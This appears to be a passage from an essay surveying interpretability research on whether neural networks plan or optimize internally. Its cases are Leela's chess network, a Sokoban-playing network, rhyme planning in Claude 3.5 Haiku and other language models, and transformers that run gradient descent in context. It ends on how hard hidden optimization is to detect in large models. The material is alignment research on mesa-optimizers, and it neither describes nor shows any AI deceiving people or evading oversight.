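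This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in puzzles like these. The puzzles were a biased sample, since many involved sacrifices, and the results were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers alternative lines. The network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions.

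Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network often looks ahead to a winning move but plays a different one. They worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it had the right move at some intermediate layer but ended up choosing another. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, look-ahead seemed to be working normally. But the late layers tend to favour safe moves, and 87 per cent of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of them.

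Jenner and colleagues had studied only puzzles that the network gets right, but the same look-ahead mechanism also turned up in puzzles that it gets wrong. Knowing about the mechanism was therefore not enough to predict the network's move without also knowing about the network's preference for safety.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a planning program. The network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

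Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of the same design. They required a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They guessed that the network's plans would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Probes for both directions did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board.

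To test whether the network used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They then added numbers taken from the probes to the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as part of the plan. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random numbers of similar size. In levels where the routes were for a box instead of the player, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

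The probes also let them watch plans develop. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes the network replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method in computer science.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested similar probes on harder levels. The first column gives a score out of 100 for how well each probe predicted what would happen. The second gives how often the researchers could change the network's behaviour by changing what the probe read. They counted a success if they could produce at least one suitable alternative.

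| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Successful interventions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Directions in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 82.5% |
| Directions in which the player will move | 72.3 | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 13.2% |

The player's future path was fairly easy to read from the activations, but altering what the probe read usually did not change where the player went. Someone relying on probes alone might have concluded that both paths were equally important parts of the plan.

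Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, although every step loses points. They suspected that this gives the network time to plan. If so, the player should circle less often when the network gets extra time anyway. Six extra rounds of computation eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles. The idea that the network plans thus led to a successful new prediction, and we would have no reason to expect this result if the network were just a collection of reflexes.

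The researchers found no sign that the network compares plans by their value. They trained a probe to read the value of a plan, and it failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network plans without searching.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed the same network in more detail. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. They inspected every channel and found that 59 store the future paths of the boxes and the player. Erasing these path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the difference was not just due to there being more of them.

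The researchers could also see how the network builds a path. The connections between channels extend each path a little at a time. An obstacle produces a negative number, which spreads back along the path and erases the last few steps, so that another path can take over. When two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other, and only the slightly stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections that caused this suppression, both paths stayed active.

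So the network does compare options, and the 2025 paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. The value that the earlier probe failed to find seems to be the path's strength. This value is unusual because it does not depend on the path's length, even though the network lost points in training for every step. The network normally takes the shorter path because that path connects the box to its target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this discovery to make it take the longer of two paths. They also strengthened the connections that extend paths, which let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

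Whether the network meets the 2019 definition depends on what "explicitly represented" means. Its preference for paths that reach a target is visible in its activations, but its preference for short paths exists only in the timing of the process. If an objective has to be written down in one place to count as explicitly represented, the network explicitly represents only part of its objective.

### Planned rhymes in language models

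A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, so it could write a rhyming couplet without choosing a rhyme until it reaches the end of the second line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected to find this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit".

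To find out how it did this, they used an approximate copy of the model, built from components that are easier to interpret. Components for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they then suppressed "rabbit" in the original model, it wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. In a test on the carrot couplet, inserting a word worked only at the line break.

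These experiments show that the model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they examined, and their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

Other models seem to rhyme differently. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of open models and found that, in the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When they replaced these activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models switched only when Ma and Rui changed the activations at the last word of the first line. To produce the rhyme, they apparently use the information at that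 word and not the copy at the line break.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires the model to represent a future word in advance and that representation to influence all the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model settles on a word in advance, from backward planning, in which it chooses earlier words to fit, such as "an" before "elephant". It reports evidence of planning in 23 open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds forward planning in the larger Qwen-3 models it tested, but little backward planning. A model that picks its rhyme early but ignores it when writing the rest of the line would therefore be planning under some definitions but not others. None of these findings shows that the models score alternatives by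 an objective, so a model could plan its rhymes without being a mesa-optimizer.

### Learned optimization in transformers

An older line of research looked for a network that learns while it runs. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, which the network had to work out from the items so far without changing its weights. They suspected that it did this by gradient descent, the same method used in training, which starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error.

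Suppose a sequence begins 1, 2, 4, and the rule is to multiply by some number *w*. The error of a guess is

½(2 − 1*w*)² + ½(4 − 2*w*)².

If we start from *w* = 0 and increase it, the error at first falls at a rate of 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. With a step size of 0.2, the new guess is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the prediction for the next item is 2 × 4 = 8.

Transformers use attention layers to combine information from different positions. A simplified attention layer can reach the same answer without calculating *w*. It multiplies the latest item, 4, by each earlier item, uses each product to weight the item that followed, and adds the results: (4 × 1) × 2 + (4 × 2) × 4 = 40. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 8 again. A single step happens to find the exact rule here, but it usually takes several steps, and so several layers.

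Von Oswald and colleagues worked out the theory first and then compared it with trained networks. Simplified one-layer networks matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. Standard seven-layer networks had errors very close to those of seven steps of a refined version of gradient descent. The researchers had tuned this version to predict the sequences well, not to imitate the networks, so the match is real evidence.

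The theory also predicted that the first layer would join each item to the one after it, because gradient descent needs such pairs, and the first layer did this. The finding helped to explain why language models sometimes get slightly worse after the first few examples of a task before they improve. If the examples alternate between questions and answers, a network that joins every pair of neighbours will also join each answer to the unrelated question after it.

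However, von Oswald and colleagues chose sequences that suit this method. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified one-layer network learns to perform a step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but leaves open what happens with other data. It is also doubtful that the network explicitly represents an objective, because the attention layer in the example gives the same answer as reducing the error would, but never calculates the error. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that solving a prediction problem in this way is not the same as behaving like an agent.

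### Is there a common mechanism?

| Network | Samples that the researchers began with | Mechanism | What the description predicted or explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's chess network | Hard puzzles that it solves | Information about a later move affects the first move | The same mechanism in puzzles it gets wrong, but not its final choice |
| Sokoban network | Levels in which a careless push can be fatal | Paths grow, compete and retreat from obstacles | Fewer circles when it has extra time; success on a larger board |
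| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rhyming couplets | Possible final words are active before the line begins | A different planned word changes the whole line |
| Small transformers | Artificial sequences with a hidden rule | Steps of gradient descent | Joining of neighbouring items; early mistakes on new tasks |

The mechanism seems stable in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and competition between paths in four other networks they trained from different random starting points. But knowing how these networks extend paths would not help anyone predict how a language model picks a rhyme, or even how Leela's network finds checkmate.

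In the first three networks, something about a possible future affects what the network does now. This might make them a functional kind, as predators are. The small transformers are harder to include, because they adjust a prediction rather than choose between futures. They count as optimizers under the 2019 definition only because it also covers learning algorithms. If few predictions hold across everything the definition covers, researchers may have to divide "optimizer" into several kinds.

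### Describing search before looking for it

Kornblith's rock collector can pick up a stone before she has a theory of what it is. But a network's activations have no obvious features like colour or hardness, so a researcher must decide what a probe should predict before training it. Bush and colleagues had to guess how a network might represent a plan before they could look for one. Goldman's problem of too many candidates also arises here, because activations contain many patterns and researchers must decide which would count as a plan.

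A researcher may therefore miss a network that optimizes in an unfamiliar way. This seems to have happened with the Sokoban network in 2024. Researchers looked for a value attached to each plan, as in an ordinary search program, and found none. If nobody had looked again, the network might have become a standard example of planning without search.

One reply is that the first description does not have to be right, because experiments can correct it. The Sokoban network is also good evidence for this, since the same research group later found the competition between paths and revised its view of what the network was doing. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation but found planning. Ma and Rui's probes gave similar results for three models, but their interventions showed that only one model used what the probes had found.

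The reply is convincing when an experiment produces a clear effect, but less so when it produces none, because the intervention may have been the wrong one. Taufeeque and colleagues saw an effect on hard Sokoban levels only after using a more precise intervention than Bush and colleagues had. Ma and Rui saw no measurable effect when they altered Gemma's attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that move information between words) one at a time, but when they altered five together, the model switched to the new rhyme 46 per cent of the time. If they had only tested the heads separately, they would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered.

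Failure to find search in a large model is even weaker evidence of its absence, because researchers understand large models much less well. Even in the Sokoban network, which has only about 1.3 million weights, researchers could not identify a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. According to the 2025 Sokoban paper, it is unresolved whether modern AI agents, which are vastly larger, optimize a goal internally.
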